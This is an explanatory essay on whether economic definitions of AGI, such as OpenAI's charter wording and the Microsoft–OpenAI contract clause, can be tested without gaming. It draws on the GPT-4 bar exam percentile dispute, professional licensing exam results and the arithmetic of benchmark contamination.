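# Can economic definitions of AGI be tested without the results being gamed?

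## Which definitions tie AGI to economic work, and what has depended on them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The term caught on around the turn of the century among computer scientists who thought their field had become too narrow, and it referred to the older ambition of building a broadly capable machine. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that these scientists were reacting to projects such as Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess.

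That ambition had no stated point of completion. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set one in its charter of April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the charter's text unchanged since at least March 2019. The definition tests whether a machine does the work better than people do, regardless of whether it understands anything or reasons as they do. This is an economic definition, meaning one under which AGI exists once AI outperforms humans at a stated share of paid work, or at tests meant to stand for that work.

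The charter has several relatives. METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that evaluates AI models, collects most of them:

- Mark Gubrud, writing about international security in 1997, described AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.
- Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a ladder of levels in 2023. It runs from "Emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person on non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", better than every skilled person.
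- METR itself uses the term for AI that automates nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even on difficult projects that last months.
- Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, looked to the whole economy in 2025 and named growth of 10%.
- A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly used a profit figure, about $100 billion.

Others define AGI as a machine that can pass the exams that lawyers, doctors and other professionals take. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, offered a version of this definition in 2024.

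The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. Software that did all desk work superbly but could do no manual work would meet METR's definition. The charter makes no exception for manual labour, so whether the software met its definition would depend on how much valuable work people do with their hands. Mitchell told Scientific American that when machines kept failing to handle objects well, the common definitions narrowed to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Whether a machine meets a definition based on growth or profit depends on customers, prices and laws as well as on what the machine can do.

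Non-economic definitions vary even more. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates generality from skill. He considers the first large language models general despite their clumsiness, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman only at a narrow task. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that, by this standard, AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term early, says today's systems still fall short because a truly intelligent one would not need to read the entire internet first.

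### Terms for tests, and for beating them

An economic definition at least looks testable. Discussing such tests takes a few terms, and a driving test can illustrate all of them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A driving test is similar, since learners face the same kinds of manoeuvre and examiners mark faults by the same rules. The threshold is the score or outcome at which the verdict changes. In Britain, a learner can pass with 15 minor faults but fails with 16, even though a driver with 16 is probably not much worse than one with 15.

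Gaming means raising a test result without an equal improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure. A learner driver who books a driving test in a quiet country town with few roundabouts has a better chance of passing but is no better at driving. Gaming doesn't require bad intent, since a learner who happens to live in that town gets the same advantage.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. For example, if customers start choosing driving schools by their pass rates, the schools have a reason to turn away nervous pupils, and customers can then learn less about the teaching from those rates.

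AI models learn from enormous quantities of text, so much of the worry is about what was in their training data. Contamination occurs when test questions, answers or close copies of them reach the model before or during the test, as when a learner driver gets the theory paper the night before. Teaching to the test is milder and harder to object to. The developer trains the model on material chosen because it resembles the test, but doesn't use the test's own questions, much as driving instructors drill pupils on the streets around the test centre.

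Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A driving test on dry roads in daylight may be a poor guide to how someone drives at night on ice, even if everyone involved is honest. Mitchell makes this kind of objection to giving AI the bar exam or the SAT, the American college admissions test. She argues that these exams cannot distinguish a machine that repeats its training data from one with flexible ability, so a machine's score does not imply what a person's would.

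### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Goodhart's law applies most strongly when something valuable depends on the result. Definitions of AGI already matter to governments because some use the term in their strategies and policies. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all of the term's meanings. The financial stakes are clearest in the agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which part of what Microsoft had bought depended for years on whether AGI existed yet.

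OpenAI and Microsoft announced their partnership on 22 July 2019. OpenAI needed a great deal of capital for computing power, and wrote that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover the cost, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. As Willison summarises the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once somebody achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter had a public definition of AGI, but it was poorly suited to a contract because two parties with opposite interests could each read "most economically valuable work" in their own favour.

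The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from a news report about an undisclosed contract. In December 2024, The Information, a technology news outlet, described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to that report, which Willison cites through a TechCrunch summary, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits totaled about $100 billion.

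The terms of October 2025 are on firmer ground, because the companies announced them. Under the new agreement, as OpenAI (2025) set it out, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration. A good deal hung on the panel's answer:

- The revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
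- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive place of its Azure cloud service in selling access to the models, would last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to models and products, by contrast, would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. The 2025 terms had therefore already lowered the stakes compared with a clause that ended all of Microsoft's rights, but they had not removed them. On the payments and the research rights, OpenAI stood to gain if AGI was verified early, and Microsoft if it was verified late. Microsoft also held roughly 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, worth about $135 billion, so its interests were not simply the reverse of OpenAI's. As the announcement describes it, the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. The announcement does not define AGI, name the panel members or describe the evidence they would weigh.

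On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". The passage Willison quotes confirms that the contract had a definition but doesn't give it, so we can only guess whether it was still the $100 billion test.

Two months later the question lost most of its commercial importance. Terms that OpenAI published on 27 April 2026 made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive through 2032 and ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both inferred from the wording that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported that reading in September when he said that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", as quoted by the newsletter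 Tech Trenches.

### The declarations of September 2026

Brockman made that remark at a press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, 129 days after the new terms. He closed the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Fried's (2026) report for Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was less definite than the headlines. In a longer version of his remarks, which Gizmodo took from Wired, he called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He predicted that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) repeats a more definite version from The Washington Post, "I think we're there", but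 even then Brockman left readers to decide for themselves. This was his personal opinion, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) points out that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI.

Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now", but left open whether the previous model, Astra or the next one reached AGI first.

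At the briefing, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI lost nothing by using it as one. The second point seems right about the contract. In March 2026 a formal declaration would still have gone to the expert panel, with the revenue share at stake, but by September it would not have changed OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. However, nothing in the public record shows that the old clause had kept Brockman from making claims about AGI, and one would expect them at a major release anyway.

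OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI in terms of economic work, played little visible part in the launch of Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman tied the start of the AGI era to computer use, meaning a model's ability to operate ordinary software as a person does. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. OpenAI had its own test of economic work, but according to Tech Trenches, the launch materials left it out. That omission does not show that Astra would have scored badly, but it left readers without a result to compare with the charter's definition.

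Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang followed within days, declaring that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported his statement on 8 September. According to Kanchwala, in *'AGI Has Arrived'*, Huang made it in a post on X that also mentioned the Nvidia hardware behind Astra. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way, so Huang was praising both a customer's product and his own. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such declaration of the year. In the first, he had cited the popularity of AI agents.

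Some researchers who tried the model were less impressed. Ben Goertzel, another early champion of the term AGI, told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and only did faster what he could already do himself. This objection is weaker under an economic definition like the one in OpenAI's charter, because an employer may pay a good deal for the same work done faster.

The AGI Society, a scholarly body that grew out of the same research community, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* on 10 September 2026, comparing the two executives' claims with the available evidence. It observed that neither statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Brockman came closest when he told Stratechery that some model around now would "cross most people's AGI threshold". That is a forecast about what people will believe, which no exam score or test of paid work could settle.

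## What must be fixed before such a definition can be tested?

Even if Brockman and Huang had both cited the definition in OpenAI's charter, nobody could have checked their claims without first deciding how to interpret it. The charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and almost every term in that definition has more than one reasonable reading. For some terms, the choice of reading alone can change whether a system counts as AGI.

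### How much help, and better than whom?

"Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much help people may give. Suppose a lawyer spends ten minutes instructing a model and two hours checking a contract that would have taken her three hours to write. The model has saved her 50 minutes, but it is debatable whether it did the work or only assisted. Similarly, according to Fried, OpenAI said when it launched Astra that the model could fill out a draft tax return from an employee's wage form, but somebody presumably has to check the draft. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking will become the scarce resource as AI agents take on longer tasks with more at stake. If so, a test that leaves out the work of checking will overstate how much work AI can take over.

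The plural "systems" could mean models that each do most valuable work, or several models that do it together. Within days of the September declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had generated the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. The AGI Society cautioned that abilities shown across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

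An economic definition must also specify which humans AI has to outperform. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) lists the best person at each task, a random person and an average over everybody as options. The choice matters because a model might draft contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a rival proposal, explicitly compares AI with a well-educated individual rather than with the combined knowledge of all such individuals, and describes its target as human-level rather than economy-level AI. That comparison is poorly suited to an economic definition, because jobs such as surgery require specialists. The natural comparison is with the people who already do each job, but the definition must still specify whether AI has to beat the median worker or the best one.

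The charter also doesn't mention cost. A model that translates slightly worse than a professional may win most of the business if it charges a hundredth of the price, and a better model may win very little at ten times the price. Other definitions explicitly include cost. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites an expert survey about machines that do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers.

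### Most of what?

"Most" needs a unit, and tasks, workers, occupations and wages are all candidates. Take an economy of 100 workers in three occupations, where AI outperforms people in the two better-paid ones:

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Does AI outperform them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-paid | 60 | $40,000 | $2.4 million | No |
| Middle | 30 | $100,000 | $3.0 million | Yes |
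| High-paid | 10 | $300,000 | $3.0 million | Yes |

AI outperforms 40% of the workers, so it falls short of "most" by headcount. But those workers earn $6 million of the $8.4 million in wages, or 71%, so it passes by wages. It also passes by occupation, with two out of three, but would fail if a statistician split the low-paid occupation into three. Counting by task has the same weakness, because tasks can also be split or combined in different ways.

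Forecasts also depend on whether the unit is tasks or jobs. In the survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that beat people at every task was 2047, but full automation of labour did not reach a 50% chance until 2116. Those forecasts are now old, but the 69-year gap is still striking because a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job.

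Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers to weight jobs by pay. As Fletcher and Khan describe his test, an AI passes for a job if an employer would hire it without knowing it was an AI, and AI becomes "transformative" once it passes for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. Weighting by pay fits the charter's word "valuable", but in the example it makes each high-paid worker count as much as seven and a half low-paid ones. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Weighting by pay would give no weight to unpaid care for a relative, for example.

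Whether physical work counts may matter more than any of this. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, classified US occupations by whether people could do them entirely from home. They found that 37% of jobs qualified and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages. An AI that could do all of those jobs and no others would fall short of "most", whether measured by jobs or by wages. The same AI would score 100% on a test that included only those jobs. The choice of country also matters, because a smaller share of jobs can be done from home in poorer economies.

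Researchers have handled physical work in different ways. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of paid work, drew on occupations that were "predominantly digital" and had high total wages. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), which models how quickly AI could automate the economy, counts only cognitive tasks but includes the thinking that goes into physical jobs such as plumbing. This approach covers much more of the economy, but it is awkward to test because customers don't pay separately for the thinking part of a repair.

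### When automated work loses its value

The charter also gives no date at which to value the work. Suppose that competition from AI cuts pay in the two automated occupations by 90%. Their combined wages fall from $6 million to $600,000, the economy's total falls to $3 million, and their share drops from 71% to 20%. In a test based on current wages, AI would outperform humans at only a fifth of valuable work, although the AI is no worse than before. Davidson expects something similar in the real economy, where "standard Baumol effects" would shrink the share of GDP that goes to tasks AI has automated.

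In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, the AI researcher Julian Togelius (2024) objects to the whole approach. He argues that work machines do better will become less valuable, and that people will mostly leave it for something else. Somebody living a thousand years ago could hardly have imagined an economy with few farmers and many management consultants, rheumatologists and software developers. He finds it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would be better than people at whatever work they invent in response to it. On this view, the threshold moves further away as machines approach it, and the definition only makes sense relative to a particular time and culture.

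The wage arithmetic supports Togelius's claim that automated work loses value, but his confidence that people will always find new work rests on history, which is a weaker guide here. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that new work has been important historically but does not appear automatically, and that it depends on whether inventions assist workers or replace them. Earlier machines were also narrow, whereas a machine with abilities as broad as a person's might learn a new occupation as fast as people could. Togelius assumes that it would not, but finding out whether it would is much of the purpose of a test of AGI.

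One reply to his objection is to use a base-year basket, a list of work and its wage weights fixed at one date. Davidson does this by weighting cognitive tasks by their economic value in 2020. In the example, AI would stay at 71% however far pay fell. Davidson acknowledges that the share of tasks AI can perform would be hard to measure, that new tasks keep appearing, and that the basket does not specify how much the AI may cost.

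A more basic problem is that machines nobody would call AGI can pass an old enough basket. If someone had drawn one up when most people farmed, tractors and combine harvesters might pass it today. Similarly, ordinary software might improve for decades until it passed a 2020 basket, yet still be unable to do most of the work people did by then. Updating the basket would bring in the new work but make scores from different years harder to compare. The choice of base year also varies, with Davidson's report using 2020 and his forum summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, using 2022.

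The other reply is to count AI as AGI only if it could still do most of the valuable work after wages had changed and people had moved to new jobs. This builds Togelius's point into the test. Farm machinery fails, as it should, because farming is now a small part of what rich economies pay for.

However, this test could also fail an AI that had transformed the economy. If AI did all office work for almost nothing, most of the remaining wages might go to people who work with their hands. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes how that could last. Moravec's paradox is that things people find effortless, such as moving around and handling objects, often take far more computing than logic or mathematics. If automating essential physical tasks takes enough computing relative to the supply, people can go on doing them for a long time and keep a share of income even as the economy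 grows. The AI could then keep failing the test for decades. Testers would also have to wait for the economy to adjust or else forecast the result.

The base-year basket seems the better choice for a test that must produce a result on a set date, because its weights already exist. But it narrows the question to whether AI can do most of the work that people did for pay in the base year.

### How one framework scores the charter

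Aguilera Briones published a framework called DAF-AGI in June 2026 for judging definitions of AGI. It rates each one low, partial or high on five criteria, according to how well independent evaluators could use it to settle whether a system qualifies. The charter's definition scores "partial" on all five:

- **Testability.** Evaluators could measure the result in principle, but the charter doesn't fix which occupations count, or whether AI must actually be doing the work or only be able to.
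- **Generality.** The definition calls for breadth, but whoever applies it selects the occupations.
- **Autonomy.** The charter names autonomy but gives no condition that an evaluator could verify.
- **Comparison.** The implied comparison is with a human worker in an occupation. How good a worker, and at what cost and quality, remains open.
- **Stability.** No record of versions governs how the baseline of occupations might change over time.

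That puts the charter in the middle of the definitions Aguilera Briones scored. A composite of popular claims that AI matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks rated low on everything except testability. *A Definition of AGI* rated high on testability, generality and comparison, because it adapts established psychological tests and names the well-educated adult as its standard.

Aguilera Briones also offers a defence of economic definitions, which is that they tie an abstract debate to a measurable social consequence, and the effect on work is a large part of why people care whether AGI arrives. The objection is that economic value is not a cognitive property. A system can displace workers because it is cheap and easy to copy, without thinking as well as they do, and it can match human thinking in work that nobody pays for. This is a serious problem for measuring intelligence, but a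 much smaller one for a government preparing for unemployment.

These scores are one person's judgement. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions and did all the scoring, and concedes that nobody has tested whether other evaluators would reach the same results. With only three grades, another reader might well mark the charter "low" on autonomy. The written reasons are therefore more useful than the grades. (The framework also includes a separate, unscored audit of who writes, certifies and can revise a definition.)

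### Choosing after the results

The charter's one-sentence definition leaves at least five choices open: whether to count workers or wages, whether to compare AI with the median worker or the best, whether to include cost, whether to allow human checking, and whether to include physical work. With two options for each, the definition yields 32 different tests. A company that can choose among them after seeing the results may well find one that supports the answer it wants, whether it wants to announce AGI or deny it.

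In the example economy, a developer that gained from AGI could report 71%, and a business partner that lost from it could report 40%. Both figures would be correct. If the two had agreed before the test to use wages as the weights, the 40% figure would have been no use to the partner. Choosing the favourable weights afterwards is a form of gaming, and people can easily do it in good faith, because they tend to find the reading that suits them more natural.

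A definition scores "low" on DAF-AGI's stability criterion if anyone can retrospectively change its threshold, tasks or method of adding up scores.

September's declarations show how many readings an open definition allows. When Brockman left users to decide whether Astra was AGI, OpenAI already had results for it on many benchmarks, and users could pick whichever reading those results supported. They could also replace the charter's definition with OpenAI's other one, "generally smarter than humans". Johnson told Information Age that this wording raises its own questions, such as which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "a very poorly defined" term. OpenAI could have removed much of the vagueness by publishing its choices before it tested Astra, but it would then have risked a clear finding that Astra was not AGI.

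## What does passing a professional exam show?

Professional exams settle many of these choices in advance, because examiners have already picked the questions, marking rules and pass mark. Thousands of people have also sat the same papers. In 2024, Jensen Huang called for a definition of AGI based on such agreed, standardised tests. According to Maruccia's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says some form of artificial general intelligence will...*, he suggested that software could qualify if it completed tasks such as bar exams, logic puzzles, economics tests and pre-med exams "eight percent better than most people". At a Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research summit that year, he predicted that in as little as five years AI would pass every test humans take, as the institute's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* reports.

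This proposal is useful because a machine can clearly fail it. Anyone with the exam papers and access to the model can repeat the test, and a developer that has agreed to the list of exams can't swap in easier ones afterwards. Each exam also has a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. People who write licensing exams also have a serious reason to write them well, since a bad exam lets incompetent doctors and lawyers practice.

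The 8% margin does need a more precise definition. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the questions correctly on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam, compared with about 68% for the average human candidate. GPT-4 beat the target if "eight percent better" means 8% more correct answers (73.4%), but just missed it if the phrase means eight percentage points (76%). "Most people" must also mean most candidates, or the target would be far too easy.

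### GPT-4 and the bar exam

GPT-4's bar exam result became the best-known exam score in AI, and the dispute over it was mostly about which test-takers to compare it with. Many US states license lawyers through the Uniform Bar Examination, which is worth 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the rest from six essays and two longer exercises, such as drafting a memo from supplied documents. Pass marks range from 260 to 273 by state.

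Katz and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the whole bar exam. Two of them, a law professor and a practising attorney, marked the written answers, which averaged 4.2 out of 6. GPT-4 scored 297 points in total, compared with 213 for the earlier ChatGPT. OpenAI searched its training data for the questions and reported finding none. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI said the model had scored "around the top 10% of test takers".

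That percentile was hard to check, because the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found the likely source in a footnote to a draft by Katz and colleagues, which relied on a chart from one recent sitting. He then recalculated the figure against four groups, using a reported score of 298:

1. **February candidates.** Illinois used to publish percentile charts for its own, similar exam. Its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower. The middle candidate got about 264 in February and 282 in July.
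2. **July candidates.** On a July chart from the same state, GPT-4 falls to about the 68th percentile.
3. **First-time candidates.** Nearly a quarter of July candidates nationally are retaking the exam. Nobody publishes the spread of scores for the rest, so Martínez estimated it. He assumed a bell curve, took the average from official data (287.6 points) and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. That puts GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile.
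4. **Candidates who passed.** Martínez then removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. By his estimates, 31% of first-timers score below 270 and 62% score below GPT-4. So GPT-4 beats 31 of every 69 people who pass, which puts it at the 45th percentile. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th.)

The written answers did worse than the total in every group:

| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
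|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

Martínez considers the written part closer to a lawyer's daily work, so the 15th percentile is the most damaging figure in the table, though also the least certain. He points out that the graders had no official marking guide and no training in marking bar exams, and at first knew they were reading GPT-4's answers. If their marks were nine points too high, GPT-4's written answers would drop below the 5th percentile of people who passed. Katz and colleagues reply that they marked conservatively, and that other lawyers who saw samples gave the same marks or higher.

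Katz and Bommarito also defended the 90th percentile figure. They told Reuters, in *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), that it was conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither reason answers the objection that February candidates are an unusually weak group. But their claim that GPT-4 passed is well supported. Its score of 297 is 24 points above even the highest pass mark, and Martínez agrees that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to change that result.

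So the same GPT-4 answers ranked in the top tenth against one group and slightly below the middle against another. Of the four groups, the candidates who passed are the most similar to working lawyers, and GPT-4 did not outperform most of them, even on an exam.

Even this group is an imperfect comparison, because a bar candidate gains almost nothing by scoring far above the pass mark. A percentile on a pass-or-fail exam therefore partly measures how hard people tried. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, published by the New York State Bar Association, Martínez compared the exam to a military fitness test, where someone who needs to run a seven-minute mile may not train to run a faster one, even if they could.

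### Why a pass means less for a machine

Answering multiple-choice questions is not part of a lawyer's job and, as Martínez notes, the Uniform Bar Examination doesn't even cover the law of any particular state. A pass is still useful evidence about a person, because human abilities tend to occur together. A typical candidate has spent seven years in higher education. Somebody who has learned enough law to pass has usually also learned to read carefully, deal with other people and notice when a problem is beyond their ability, although the exam tests little of that directly.

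There is some evidence that licensing exams predict more than exam results. *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?*, a study of rehabilitation exams, cites research linking passes to better patient outcomes. The evidence in *Accuracy Is Not Enough* only links one exam to another, as orthopaedic trainees who do well on an annual exam also tend to pass their later board exam.

The same links may not hold for a machine. A language model can absorb every legal textbook without ever meeting a client, and it takes a closed-book exam with much of the book effectively in its memory. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving AI human exams to strapping a heart monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a zero would not mean what it means for a person.

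They state the missing condition formally. A common model of a test treats the score on each question as

X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the ability that the test is supposed to measure, λ is how strongly the question reflects that ability, α is a fixed offset for the question and ε is noise. Psychologists estimate these values from the answers of a particular population. To carry the test over to another group, they need "measurement invariance", which means that people and machines with the same ability would have the same chance of getting each score. Suppose a question about a filing deadline mostly separates diligent law students from careless ones. A model might simply remember the deadline, in which case its answer would reveal nothing about diligence, and λ would be close to zero.

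Sühr and colleagues demonstrate the problem using a personality test, where it is probably worse than in a law exam. They claim only that a human test can't establish that models have the human traits without fresh validation, not that models lack those traits. An economic definition may not need even that validation, because an employer doesn't care whether a model and a lawyer reach the right answer through the same ability, as long as models that score well on the exam also do good work. Researchers can check this by giving the same models an exam and some work.

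In November 2026, Han, Zhao and colleagues tested 28 models in *LegalScope*, using 861 questions from legal exams in four countries and 276 tasks based on 56 Chinese court judgments. For each task, the models had to write a short argument for or against the court's treatment of an issue, recalling the relevant law from memory. Across all 28 models, exam scores and case scores had a correlation of 0.817, where 1 would be perfect, so models that did better on exams usually argued cases better too.

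However, a threshold for AGI concerns the best models, and the link looks much weaker among them. For the nine models with the highest exam scores, the correlation between exam and case scores is only about 0.1 in the published figures, although nine is a small sample. Three of Google's Gemini models scored about 85 out of 100 on the exams but only 73 or 74 on the cases. xAI's Grok 4.5 had the same exam score as Grok 4.3 but scored ten points higher on the cases.

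The case scores are doubtful. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, marked the answers and gave the top score to a version of GPT-5.5. Two practising lawyers marked a sample of ten tasks and ranked a Qwen model first. Their marks for individual answers correlated with the automatic marks at only 0.312, compared with 0.910 between human and automatic marks on the exams. The tasks were also very different from legal practice, because the researchers had already organised the facts into a summary and no client was involved.

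### How well current models do

Medicine offers the cleanest test, because researchers have used an exam that the models could not have seen. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, gave the 2025 Japanese medical licensing exam to GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Japanese health ministry released the questions and answers on 28 April 2025, after all four models' training data ended. The researchers switched off web search for every model except Grok, which they told not to search. Each model answered between 384 and 386 of the 400 questions correctly. Even on questions that fewer than 70% of medical students got right, the models scored between 90% and 95%.

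This exam is saturated, meaning top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. Four mid-2025 models from four companies finished within two questions of each other, and newer models have very little room to do better. Saturation can also make Huang's margin impossible to reach, because if people average more than about 93% on an exam, even a perfect score can't be 8% better.

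Models now get close to full marks in much of finance too. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 980 mock questions for the three-level Chartered Financial Analyst qualification. The 2023-era ChatGPT failed all three levels. By late 2025 the best scores were 97.6% on Level I and 94.3% on Level II. On Level III, which includes written answers, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 92.0% on the written part, but another model marked it and may have favoured long answers. The mock exams were recent and behind a paywall, so leaked questions are less likely, though Patel and colleagues couldn't rule them out. Ethics was a weak spot. On Level II, GPT-5 got every economics question right but missed four of the 24 on ethics.

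Law exams leave more room. The best exam score in *LegalScope* was 88 out of 100, even though some of the questions may have been in the models' training data. Written papers seem to be harder for models than multiple choice:

- In India, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers on objective papers, according to *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025). On written papers from another Indian legal exam, all five graders gave the human answers higher total marks.
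- In Japan, *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) reports the first pass by a language model under the exam's original question format and grading scale. The researchers had not yet tried the essay part.
- *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) finds the same pattern in earlier results from the United States and Brazil, with models doing well on multiple choice and struggling with open-ended tasks.

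Scores also drop in more specialised fields. On a Polish cardiology exam from spring 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination* reports 79.2% for GPT-5 and an average of 72.5% for the 153 physicians who sat it, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tested a much smaller model on the US exam for nuclear reactor operators, and the model initially scored about 52%. Its size explains some of that, but according to the study, the web also has far more text about medicine and law than about operating reactors. A list of exams drawn from law, medicine and economics, like Huang's, therefore favours the fields with the most text for models to train on.

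On bar and medical exams, models have got there well ahead of Huang's five-year forecast. Yet he cited no exam in his September declaration.

### What unseen exams still measure

Exam scores are still useful. A model can't have memorised the answers to an unreleased exam, so the Japanese result is good evidence of real medical knowledge. Liu and colleagues also gave the models the 2019 exam, which could have been in their training data, and found no significant difference between the two years. If the models had mainly been recalling old answers, they should have done noticeably worse on the new exam. Knowledge is also a large part of what clients pay professionals for. A model that failed the exam badly would be a poor candidate for a doctor's work, so exams can rule out some systems.

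The remaining mistakes are a reason to be cautious about what a pass shows. In some, the models misread scans, including by confusing left and right. In others, they had trouble deciding what to do first when a clinical question gave a lot of context. Doctors make such decisions all the time, but a model that often gets them wrong can still score 96% if the exam contains few of them.

There is also evidence that models rely partly on the form of the questions. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports that scores fell when researchers altered the questions. A check for leaked questions found only limited signs of leakage, which didn't match the size of the drops. A new exam in a familiar format may not expose this weakness, because models can learn the format from years of published exams, as human candidates do.

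## How do leaked questions and training for the test raise scores?

Most AI benchmarks, unlike the 2025 Japanese medical exam, were already public when developers trained the models that take them, so part of a model's score may come from exposure to the test. A model can be trained on exact copies of the questions, on reworded or translated versions, or on similar tasks, or it can look up answers during the test. Training on similar tasks is teaching to the test, and the other three are contamination.

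### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose that a share c of a test's questions has leaked. If a model scores m on the leaked questions and a on the rest, then

observed score = c × m + (1 − c) × a

Suppose a test of paid work has a threshold of 50%, and 20% of its tasks have leaked. A model that gets 95% of the leaked tasks right and 45% of the others scores 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.55. It passes, although it can do fewer than half of the tasks it hasn't seen. If only 10% of the tasks had leaked, it would still have scored 50%, which is the threshold.

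The inflation is the observed score minus a, which equals c × (m − a). A leak therefore helps weak models most. If the same model got 90% of the unseen tasks right, the 20% leak would add only one percentage point. This is one reason researchers can prove that a test leaked and still find that strong models gained little.

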